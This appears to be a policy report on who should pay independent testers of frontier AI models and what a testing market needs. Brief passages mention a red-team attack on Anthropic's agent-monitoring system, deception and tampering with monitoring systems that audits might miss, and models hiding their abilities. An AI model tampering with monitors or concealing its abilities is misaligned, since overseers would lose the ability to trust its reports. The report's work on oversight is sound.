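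Readers can rarely check such terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, but relied on outward signs of the evaluators' independence because the contracts were not public. The simplest improvement to direct contracts would be to publish them with any trade secrets removed. Transluce came close when it listed the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI.

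*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger terms for testers who work inside a developer. The tester should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The tester should publish a detailed report at least every three months. A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body.

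Charnock and colleagues also discuss who decides when an assessment takes place. A tester that can arrive unannounced sees ordinary working conditions instead of conditions the developer has prepared for a date it chose. They recommend continuous assessment, which removes most of the developer's control over timing.

They cite a small example of what a tester can find inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The findings were useful, although Anthropic controlled the invitation and the assessment covered only a narrow part of the company's work.

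### Paying through a trust

A contract can weaken the threat of dismissal by making the developer pay in advance. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals about removed posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which meant it could not take the money back. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract.

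Suppose an AI developer puts $50 million into a similar trust to pay a tester $10 million a year. If the tester publishes a damaging report in the first year, it still has four years of income. By the fifth year it needs the developer to add more money, so it depends on the developer much as it would under an ordinary contract. The Oversight Board has this weakness, since it depends entirely on Meta for new funding.

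The developer could instead pay for a single, non-renewable term. The tester would then gain nothing from pleasing that developer, but it would still want work from others. A term limit may therefore achieve little on its own. Gujarat used to limit auditors to three years at the same plant, but an auditor that had to leave one plant still needed another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency probably helped.

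### The AI Assessment Fund

A pooled fund removes the direct contract between developer and tester. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Donors could also contribute.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or 50 cents for every $1,000. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and computer chips. They estimate that the leading companies each spend between $19 billion and $100 billion a year on these assets, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large American companies typically pay their financial auditors.

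Spending has grown since they wrote. Meta planned to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026, and 0.05% of that is $72.5 million. That figure is an upper bound, because some of the spending is for things other than general-purpose AI. Even so, one company's contribution could be about as large as the $71 million in commitments METR raised over six months.

The proposed rate looks low compared with the average of $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest under its partnership with Accenture. At 0.05%, a company would have to spend $400 billion a year on AI to owe that much. The comparison is rough because some of Anthropic's investment may not go to testing fees, but it suggests that a fund at this rate could not pay for that kind of assessment at every leading developer.

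Capital expenditure is also an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing power has much lower capital expenditure than one that builds its own data centres, even if it trains equally powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power. A formula based on total spending on computing power, whether rented or owned, would treat developers more evenly, but the fund would need to see confidential contracts to check the figures.

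Unlike the failure-dependent fees described earlier, a charge on spending stays the same however many failures the tester finds. The advantage is that the developer can't reduce the charge by hiding failures, but it also gets no reduction for fixing them early.

The fund also makes thorough tests cheaper for the developer that undergoes them. If six developers share all costs equally and one developer's model needs an extra $6 million of testing, that developer pays only $1 million of it. Developers would have less reason to ask for a narrow test to save money, although they would still lose sales if the test took longer.

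### Who supports a pool?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. When it announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", AFP reports. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, draws attention to the awkward result that Anthropic is paying for an arrangement it considers second best.

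Anthropic's statement commits the company to very little, because it gives no date for a change and the fund it supports does not exist. A stronger commitment would be to move the Accenture money into a pool once other developers agree to contribute.

OpenAI and Google have already pooled money for safety research. With Anthropic and Microsoft, they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and backed its AI Safety Fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to start the AI Assessment Fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund. However, developers concede much less by paying into a research fund than by letting a fund decide who examines their unreleased models.

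Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned that a few entities should not control oversight, according to AFP. His warning, though not about payment, also applies to a fund that chooses every tester. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute alongside companies, which would at least give the fund a second source of money.

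### How a fund would assign testers

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a compulsory fund could work. A law would require developers to pay in advance. One public or independent body would decide which testers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the testers and pay them. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

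An assignment would go through several steps:

1. Qualified testers submit plans that set out what they would examine, how, and what access they need.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects plans that fall short on expertise, methods or security.
3. It compares prices only among the remaining plans. If several are suitable, it either rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot name a replacement.
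5. The administrator pays as the tester completes agreed stages of the work, such as collecting data and delivering the final assessment.

The administrator could make these payments without reading the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues think that reading them could threaten its impartiality. They also oppose paying testers more for finding more failures. The developer would receive the full report early, but so would the body that licenses testers.

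Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the developers nor the original tester could veto either. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the reserve would give testers more reason to do their work properly, because someone might repeat it.

Kalkar and colleagues take much of this design from existing bodies, but none of those bodies does everything the design requires. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting compulsory fees, but it provides no evidence about what happens when a central body assigns auditors.

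Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. But it can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which is one of the powers that a pool would remove.

### Developers that refuse to join

A voluntary fund loses money whenever a developer stays out. Suppose six developers split a $180 million budget equally, so each pays $30 million. If one leaves, the other five must pay $36 million each to keep the budget the same, and if a second leaves, the remaining four must pay $45 million each. Each departure gives the others more reason to leave. A fixed rate such as 0.05% prevents their bills from rising, but then the budget shrinks.

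Developers that expect the worst results are the most likely to stay out of a testing fund. If the fund tests only its members, it could examine the most careful companies while the others release models without outside scrutiny. The fund could publish a list of its members, but customers might ignore the list for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of silence.

The garment industry has a voluntary scheme of this kind. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on factory safety, pay on a sliding scale for its central staff and national programmes. Kalkar and colleagues consider the scale a useful model for AI but point out that the scheme depends on brands choosing to sign.

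Governments could give developers a financial reason to contribute without passing a general law on AI, for instance by buying models only from those that do. That would matter less to a developer with few government customers. Only a compulsory levy would require every developer operating in the country to pay.

### Capture of the fund

Developers may also join a fund and then gain control of it. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run their proposed fund, with input from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members. Companies are more likely to join a fund that they help to design, but they could also use that influence to keep strict testers off the approved list or to approve only lenient testing methods. Kalkar and colleagues would give developers and testers no role in governing the administrator, although companies could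 offer technical advice on its requests for bids.

If developers captured a fund, that could be worse than a single client pressuring its tester. Suppose a tester earns all of its $10 million annual income from the fund, and a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, after which the fund would drop the tester. Leniency then costs the tester $0.5 million on average. If the fund ignores developers' complaints, an honest report costs the tester nothing. But if developers have enough influence that displeasing them carries a 10% chance of being dropped, honesty costs $1 million on average, and the tester does better by being lenient.

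When one fund is the only payer, a tester has the same income at stake whether its report is honest or lenient. It therefore benefits from honesty only if the fund is less likely to punish an honest report than to discover a lenient one. Under separate contracts, a tester that loses one client can survive on the others. Testers in a pool would be safer with some outside income. A public record of why the fund stopped using a tester would also make the fund safer.

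The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, offers a model for partly protecting testers from the developers who pay them. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, although they often want different things from its research. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. An AI fund could likewise have one committee assign the testers and another check the quality of their reports, so that a developer would have to influence both.

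Koivula and Tlaie add a protected channel for testers to report interference, penalties for companies that retaliate, and rotation of testers after a set period. These measures protect a tester against an individual developer, but they help less if the people who run the fund apply the pressure.

### Slow or badly matched assignments

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because most qualified auditors could measure the same pollutants. AI testers are far more specialised. If a fund has ten testers and only two understand biological weapons, a random draw has an 80% chance of picking someone unqualified to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this by approving testers only for defined types of work and choosing among those with the right skills.

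Choosing at random among qualified testers protects independence only when there are enough of them. If there are only two, a developer can guess which one will be chosen, and both may know the developer's staff well.

Time may be a greater problem. According to a tracker cited by Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months. If bidding and objections take three weeks and the test takes four, the process would take seven of the roughly nine weeks between releases. A developer that gives testers only 10 to 14 days' notice would release its model before the fund had chosen a tester.

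The fund could shorten the delay before each release by assigning testers in advance. For example, it could appoint a main tester and a reserve for each developer at the start of the year, so that they have time to prepare secure equipment and learn the company's systems. It could then call in specialists for particular risks. The drawback is that a year-long assignment also gives the tester and the developer time to grow friendly.

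### Fees paid to a government agency

An agency that charges developers can test models with its own staff or hire outside testers. Developers cannot replace the agency with a more lenient one, but they may still influence it through the law that sets its fees. Drug companies, nuclear operators and online platforms already pay fees for public oversight, with different results.

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help pay for FDA staff to review the results of their clinical trials. The companies still run and pay for the trials themselves. A similar system for AI would fund outside reviews of developers' own tests, much like METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but would not by itself pay for new tests.

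In return for the fees, the FDA hired more reviewers and agreed to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines, typically ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In recent years, fees have covered around two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

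Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines harmed patients. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market. FDA staff objected that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their main conclusion.

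Drug companies can't dismiss their FDA reviewers, so if the deadlines did cause harm, they did so without the threat of dismissal that worries people about direct contracts. The industry's influence comes from the fees' renewal, which Congress must approve every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals with the industry. AI developers would have a strong interest in similar deadlines, because a day of delay can cost them more than the whole test.

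The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges hourly fees for work on particular applications and annual fees to licence holders. Congress sets the budget, so the commission cannot enlarge it by billing more hours.

Hourly charges fall most heavily on companies with unfamiliar designs, because reviewers need longer to understand them. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 provided for a lower hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants. Annual fees cause trouble when reactors close, because fewer remain to share the commission's fixed costs. Partly for this reason, Congress limited the annual fees of operating reactors in 2019. An AI agency would have only a handful of large payers from the start, so losing one would leave a larger share of its costs uncovered.

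**Online platforms.** Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee depends partly on the number of users and cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. The AI Assessment Fund uses the same percentage but applies it to spending. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, no matter how many users it has, and Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the rest. An AI developer that spent heavily and reported a loss would pay nothing under a fee like this.

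Meta and TikTok challenged the EU's supervision fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their first fees, because the European Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so the Commission could correct this. The ruling did not question whether the EU may charge for supervision. Lawmakers who want an AI levy could avoid the same dispute by putting the method in the law itself.

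### Insurers as payers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses can hire a tester and recover the cost through the premium. Koivula and Tlaie trace this idea to a German brewery where a steam boiler exploded in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association had to pay for explosions, it had a good reason to inspect strictly. It became the first of the inspection companies known as TÜV.

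Suppose an AI developer wants insurance against a $100 million loss that has a 10% chance of happening, and a $2 million test would halve that chance. Before the insurer's profit and other costs, the insurance costs $10 million without the test and $7 million with it ($5 million for the remaining risk and $2 million for the test). The insurer can therefore offer a $3 million discount to a developer that accepts the test.

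The discount gives the developer enough reason to test only if the delay costs it less than $3 million. In the earlier example, a test cost the developer $8 million in lost profit, so it would choose the more expensive policy and skip the test. If one insurer insisted on testing, the developer could move to another that did not.

Koivula and Tlaie expect insurance premium discounts to encourage testing, but they see a difficulty because one widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Car accidents happen separately, so an insurer can spread their cost across many drivers. Koivula and Tlaie argue that the law must first make clear who is liable for damage caused by an AI model.

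Having insurers pay for the tests would also do little to inform the public. The insurer sees the report first and has no obvious reason to publish it, because rival insurers could use the findings without paying for them. A regulator could require insurers to share serious findings, but developers might then be less willing to buy cover that involves a test.

### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for tests without doing business with developers. METR lists foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters, along with individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute. METR has so many supporters that losing one would hurt it less than losing a client would hurt a tester with only two or three.

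Donors still influence testing by choosing which organisations and risks to support. They may favour work on catastrophic risks over work on everyday harms, or prefer testers whose outlook they share. A donor may also own shares in a developer or have friends who run one. Critics who question METR's ties to Anthropic's investors are concerned about this kind of conflict. Publishing donors' names helps readers look for such connections.

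Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic money as unpredictable and too limited for the amount of testing they expect. Such funding also relieves developers of a cost their own products create. If a charity spends $10 million on testing a model, the developer gets the information for free, and the charity has $10 million less for problems that no company could be made to pay for. Donations may be better spent on developing new tests or investigating a developer that refuses to pay.

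### Payment does not guarantee access

A fund that hires an excellent tester may still have no way to make a developer give the tester access to its systems. Anthropic's arrangements show that access is separate from payment, since METR has the widest access and takes no money from the company. A developer can also agree to a test and then withhold the most important records.

A voluntary fund could require its members to give testers access, but a developer that disliked a request could leave the fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring access by law instead. The tester would state what it needed before it began, and the body that licenses testers would decide whether the request was reasonable. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

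They would also let testers report that they had too little evidence to judge. Suppose a developer makes ten safety claims, and the tester confirms six but cannot see the records behind the other four. The report should list those four as unverified. If the tester instead reported that it had found no problems, the developer would benefit from withholding the records.

Testers want some of the same rights under voluntary agreements. In October 2026, according to Reuters, METR proposed that developers let testers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that testers disclose redactions and limits on their access. That month, Jefferson Public Radio reported on a letter from more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, who suggested giving several testing groups the same access as a developer's own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to hide a problem by shutting out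 one group.

A legal right of access would need new institutions as well as new powers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design, including the fund's administrator and the body that would license testers, either do not exist or lack the authority to do this work.

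## What does a market of specialised testing firms need?

A fund or a law could settle who pays for tests and what testers may see, but somebody would still have to do the work. A specialised testing firm earns most of its income from examining AI models, so it needs enough paid work each year to keep its staff. A market of such firms has seven requirements:

- a defined service whose reports readers can compare
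- regular demand
- enough clients that none dominates a firm's income
- guaranteed access to models and records
- a way to tell good testers from bad ones
- enough skilled staff and computing power
- a penalty for careless testing

None of them was fully in place at the end of 2026.

### A service that readers can compare

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three jobs for outside testers: checking the developer's own tests, examining the model with the testers' own methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Extra staff can be useful, but they do not check the developer's conclusions, so a statement that outsiders took part in testing does not show whether any of them checked those conclusions.

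The Forum also acknowledges that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Suppose one tester reports that a model completed 20% of the hacking tasks it was given, and another reports 60% for a rival model. If the tasks differed in difficulty, a reader cannot tell from these figures which model is more dangerous.

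Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make audits comparable. The level describes how thorough an audit is and how much the auditor takes on trust. It does not grade the developer, since a very thorough audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it could still miss | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of the model, its chain of thought, the ability to switch off safety filters, and some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, and anything the developer hides | One organisation or a small team |
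| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, samples of logs, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous oversight; full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect |
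| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of software and hardware, plus surprise inspections, on the assumption that the developer may be cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion, and chips that someone tampered with before delivery | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, a tester might report that it found no sign of a dangerous hacking ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, it could add that it had repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules. At AAL-3, it could confirm that the developer had not hidden a large training run.

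In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both.

OpenAI's November assessments fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo has four months and can see training data and monitoring systems, but OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. METR has wider access at Anthropic but cannot see the models' architecture, so it lacks the full technical access that AAL-3 requires. AAL-2 also calls for accredited testers, and accreditation for tests of the most advanced models is still being planned.

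### Regular demand

A testing firm has to hire and train people before it knows how much work it will get. If a firm has 32 employees and each costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and secure offices, it spends about $1.3 million a month. Three months without work would cost it $4 million. A firm that expects such gaps will stay small or take other work, such as helping developers improve their models.

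"You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this," Venkatasubramanian told CNBC. The best source of demand at the end of 2026 was the White House accord. Reuters reported that its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The White House statement set that deadline but no minimum amount of testing, so a testing firm could not safely hire staff based on it.

Audit conclusions that expire would give testing firms steadier work, because developers would need a tester all year. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to become invalid when the developer makes a material change, such as weakening a safety filter or connecting the model to a new tool. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examining new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

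### How many firms could the work support?

Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year and pay $2 million for outside tests of each model. The market would be worth 8 × 4 × $2 million = $64 million a year, slightly less than METR alone raised in commitments over six months of 2026. At $500,000 per employee, that revenue would support 128 people, or four firms of 32.

The price of a test is the most uncertain of these numbers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year, but they describe these estimates as very uncertain. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

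| Assumption | Market per year | People it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $64 million | 128 |
| Only the six accord signatories buy tests | $48 million | 96 |
| Each developer releases a model every two months | $96 million | 192 |
| Each test costs $450,000, the middle of the AAL-1 range | $14.4 million | 29 |
| Each developer pays $5 million a year for continuous auditing | $40 million | 80 |
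| Each developer pays $30 million a year, the middle of the range proposed for the AI Assessment Fund | $240 million | 480 |
| Each developer spends $200 million a year, as Anthropic expects to do under its Accenture partnership | $1.6 billion | 3,200 |

The number of developers matters much less than how thoroughly they want outsiders to test their models. The market could not keep one firm of 32 people busy if every developer bought the cheapest kind of audit, but it could support 100 such firms if they all spent as much as Anthropic plans to. Some of Anthropic's money, however, will go into building capacity instead of fees.

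### Enough clients that none dominates

In the original example, each of the four firms earns $16 million a year from two developers. A firm that lost one developer would lose half its income and probably have to lay off 16 of its 32 employees. It would find the client hard to replace, because there are only six other developers and each already has a tester.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI testers could meet such a limit. If there were eight developers and a firm tested all of them for equal fees, each would provide 12.5% of the total, which is over the 10% limit. The firm would need at least seven such clients to meet the 15% limit.

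The four firms could reduce their dependence on individual developers by dividing the work by subject. One might test every developer's models for biological dangers, another for hacking, a third for deception and a fourth for weak security. Each firm would still earn $16 million, but it would get $2 million from each of eight developers, and losing one developer would eliminate four of its jobs instead of 16. But each subject would have only one supplier, so nobody else could readily repeat that firm's tests.

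### What other customers would add

Suppose 50 smaller developers each buy one $200,000 test a year. That adds $10 million, which does not change the market much. If 2,000 companies that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals, each spend $50,000 on checks, they add $100 million, more than the eight large developers spend in the original example.

These customers could also make testers more independent. If a firm that earned $16 million from two developers also earned $40 million from companies that deploy AI, each developer would provide about 14% of its income instead of half. But the firm's employees who handled the developers' accounts might still depend on them, as the Andersen partners who handled Enron's account depended on Enron.

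Britain has the most detailed figures on this wider market, which officials call AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance and employed about 12,600 people. They produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, the value of their output minus what they bought from other businesses.

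Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main lines of business, and 33 companies that had built assurance for their own use of AI. The specialists produced £0.36 billion, an average of about £4.3 million each.

This work includes advice, training and software that helps companies manage AI, and most of it is very different from testing the newest models for dangerous abilities. The specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% knew about compliance audits but only 35% knew about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is much closer than compliance auditing to what METR or SecureBio does.

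Forecasts for the UK market vary widely. DSIT predicted in 2024 that it could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18.5% a year. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible figure to £18.8 billion, provided that businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI. Reaching that figure would require growth of about 30% a year. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion, so the difference comes from their assumptions about the future.

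The roadmap treats highly capable AI separately. It set up a fund to develop new ways of assessing such systems, worth £11 million, or about 1% of the value that the whole UK assurance market produced in 2024. The roadmap also distinguishes the AI Security Institute's work on the security risks of advanced AI from assurance in the rest of the economy.

Demand from ordinary businesses seems to be growing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors now ask for evidence of assurance, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. techUK is a trade association whose members sell these services, so it has an incentive to be optimistic.

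### Guaranteed access

A firm that hires a dozen biologists to test AI models needs to know that developers will give it access. Without that assurance, investors are funding a business that its customers or their competitors can shut down by refusing access. At the end of 2026, access to unreleased models still depended mainly on agreements that developers could narrow or decline to renew.

The UK government found that companies often withhold information in ordinary AI assurance too, because they want to protect trade secrets or do not know what an assessor needs. It asked a new consortium to list the information that each type of assessment requires, so that assessors and their clients can agree on it before work begins.

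Secure enclaves may eventually reduce developers' fear of leaks. These are protected computing environments in which a tester can examine a model without copying it and the developer cannot see the test questions. The nonprofit OpenMined has worked on them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues note that these trials have used only small models that are not in commercial service.

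They also suggest a response that needs no new technology. When a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors may do when a company withholds its records. That would penalise secrecy, but only if the auditor could risk offending the client.

### Telling good testers from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. His example was used cars, but the same can happen to safety testing, which is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after buying it.

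Suppose a careful test costs a firm $2 million and a shallow one costs $500,000, and the two reports look alike. The careful firm has to charge at least $2 million to cover its costs, while its rival can charge $1 million and make a $500,000 profit. A developer that sees no difference hires the cheaper firm, so the careful firm must lower its standards or leave the market.

An auditor makes the same complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects auditors who do proper work from those who undercut them. Auditors like him would benefit from rules that kept out cheap rivals, but the economic argument does not depend on his motives.

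More competition would make the problem worse because each new firm would push prices down further. Even a developer that could recognise a good test might choose a lenient one, much as drivers in Chile helped lenient vehicle inspection stations succeed.

Accreditation is formal recognition by a public or professional body that a tester is competent and independent. It can exclude unskilled firms, but it cannot show how hard a firm worked on a particular test. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years, yet many still reported false readings. A market therefore also needs back-checks, in which a second tester repeats some of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment.

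Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors and a separate oversight body. The scheme would have a basic qualification and extra ones for subjects such as biological risks and computer security. The oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB for financial auditors, could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether it reached the same conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI tests are difficult to repeat. The second tester needs a nearly identical model, the exact questions and the original scoring rules, and the model may still answer differently each time. An oversight body could more easily check whether the first tester did the work it described and whether its records support its conclusions. A firm that claimed 1,000 trials but could produce records of only 100 would fail that check even if its conclusion were right.

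The UK government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals because the market was too young for the other two. Certifying methods could give the impression that experts agreed on best practice when they did not. It can also be slow. Under one system for cybersecurity products, certification took an average of six months to a year, long enough for a leading AI developer to release several models.

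*Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, published by a group of UK regulators called the DRCF, reports that most of the assessors consulted wanted widely accepted technical standards and accreditation based on them. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers how a company is managed, so a certificate would not show whether its latest model can deceive people or attack computers.

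The consortium preparing the UK's new profession began work only in June 2026. In its first year, it is meant to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and the list of information requirements. Professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

### Skilled staff and computing power

The $64 million example also gives a rough staffing estimate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If each of the 32 annual releases needs tests for four threats, and each test occupies 12 people for a month, the work takes 1,536 person-months, or 128 full-time jobs. That is the number of jobs $64 million would pay for, and more than two and a half times METR's full-time staff.

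The 12,600 people in the UK's assurance industry could not simply fill those jobs, because their current work rarely requires knowing how to build a biological weapon or how a model might hide its abilities. techUK reports a shortage even of general assessors who combine technical, legal and ethical knowledge with experience of a particular industry. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

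Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Excluding everyone who owns shares in the developer, as AEF-1 does, might leave too few experts. The proposed compromise would bar anyone who leads an audit from owning shares directly in the developer and require other members of the team to disclose theirs.

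Testing firms need computing power, which can cost more than the fee they receive. Suppose a tester sets a model 200 tasks, runs each one ten times, and pays $50 per run. Testing one version of the model costs $100,000, and testing five checkpoints costs $500,000, a quarter of the $2 million fee. If longer tasks raise the price to $500 per run, testing the five checkpoints costs $5 million.

Developers can supply testers with free computing power, as OpenAI does for Transluce. But a developer that limits this computing power influences how many dangerous abilities the tester has time to find. A testing firm with its own budget could pay for ordinary access to a released model, but would still need the developer's help to run an unreleased one. Automation may make audits cheaper, though Brundage and colleagues expect that testers may have to spend the savings on more computing power as the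 risks grow.

### A penalty for careless testing

The firm in the earlier example can save $1.5 million by charging for a careful test and doing a shallow one. If an oversight body repeats one test in five and recognises careless work half the time, the firm has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty must then cost the firm more than $15 million for careful work to be more profitable.

Losing accreditation might not be a large enough penalty for a testing firm. A firm with $16 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $1.6 million a year, so the penalty would have to exceed nine years of profit. The oversight body could add a fine or ban the people responsible from the profession. It could also repeat half of all tests instead of one in five, which would reduce the necessary penalty to $6 million. But at $2 million per test, repeating half of 32 tests would cost $32 million a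 year, compared with about $13 million for one in five.

The accord provides none of this. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification process. A careless tester may lose its reputation, but only if someone discovers the carelessness.

Lawsuits could penalise bad testing, but they may also deter careful firms. A tester that makes $200,000 in profit on a $2 million test would refuse the job if it expected a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million to defend, because the expected legal cost of $250,000 would exceed its profit. Brundage and colleagues worry that testers would turn down the most dangerous models for this reason. The developer might also sue if an unfavourable report hurt its share price.

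They recommend protecting testers who follow established good practice from some lawsuits. Victims must still have someone to sue. A tester worth a few million dollars could not compensate the victims of a major accident, so most of the liability would have to stay with the developer.

### When governments do the testing

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems to see when public bodies examine companies themselves and when they leave that to private firms. Eight were American: civil aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The ninth was the European Union's system for large online platforms.

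An audit involves designing the rules and methods, collecting evidence and judging it. In the audits studied, governments did more of this work when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. Governments also did more in industries with only a few large companies, where the number of audits was manageable.

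In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. In the radio device market, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. Radio devices are numerous and varied, faulty ones usually do limited harm, and laboratories can test them without seeing state secrets.

By these criteria, governments should run the most dangerous AI tests. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run tests that need deep access to a model and concern threats to national security. Private firms could examine a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only ordinary use of the model. The government would check the quality of the firms' work.

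Governments would need many more people for this. The table shows how many US government staff work on audits in five of the industries, and the equivalent number for an industry the size of American generative AI in 2024. Stein and colleagues estimate that size at $25 billion.

| Industry | Government audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
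| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large economy such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if the risks remain high. They call the estimates rough. The nuclear row, for example, scales a figure of 40 people up to as many as 2,000. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of testing, because a developer can double its sales without releasing another model.

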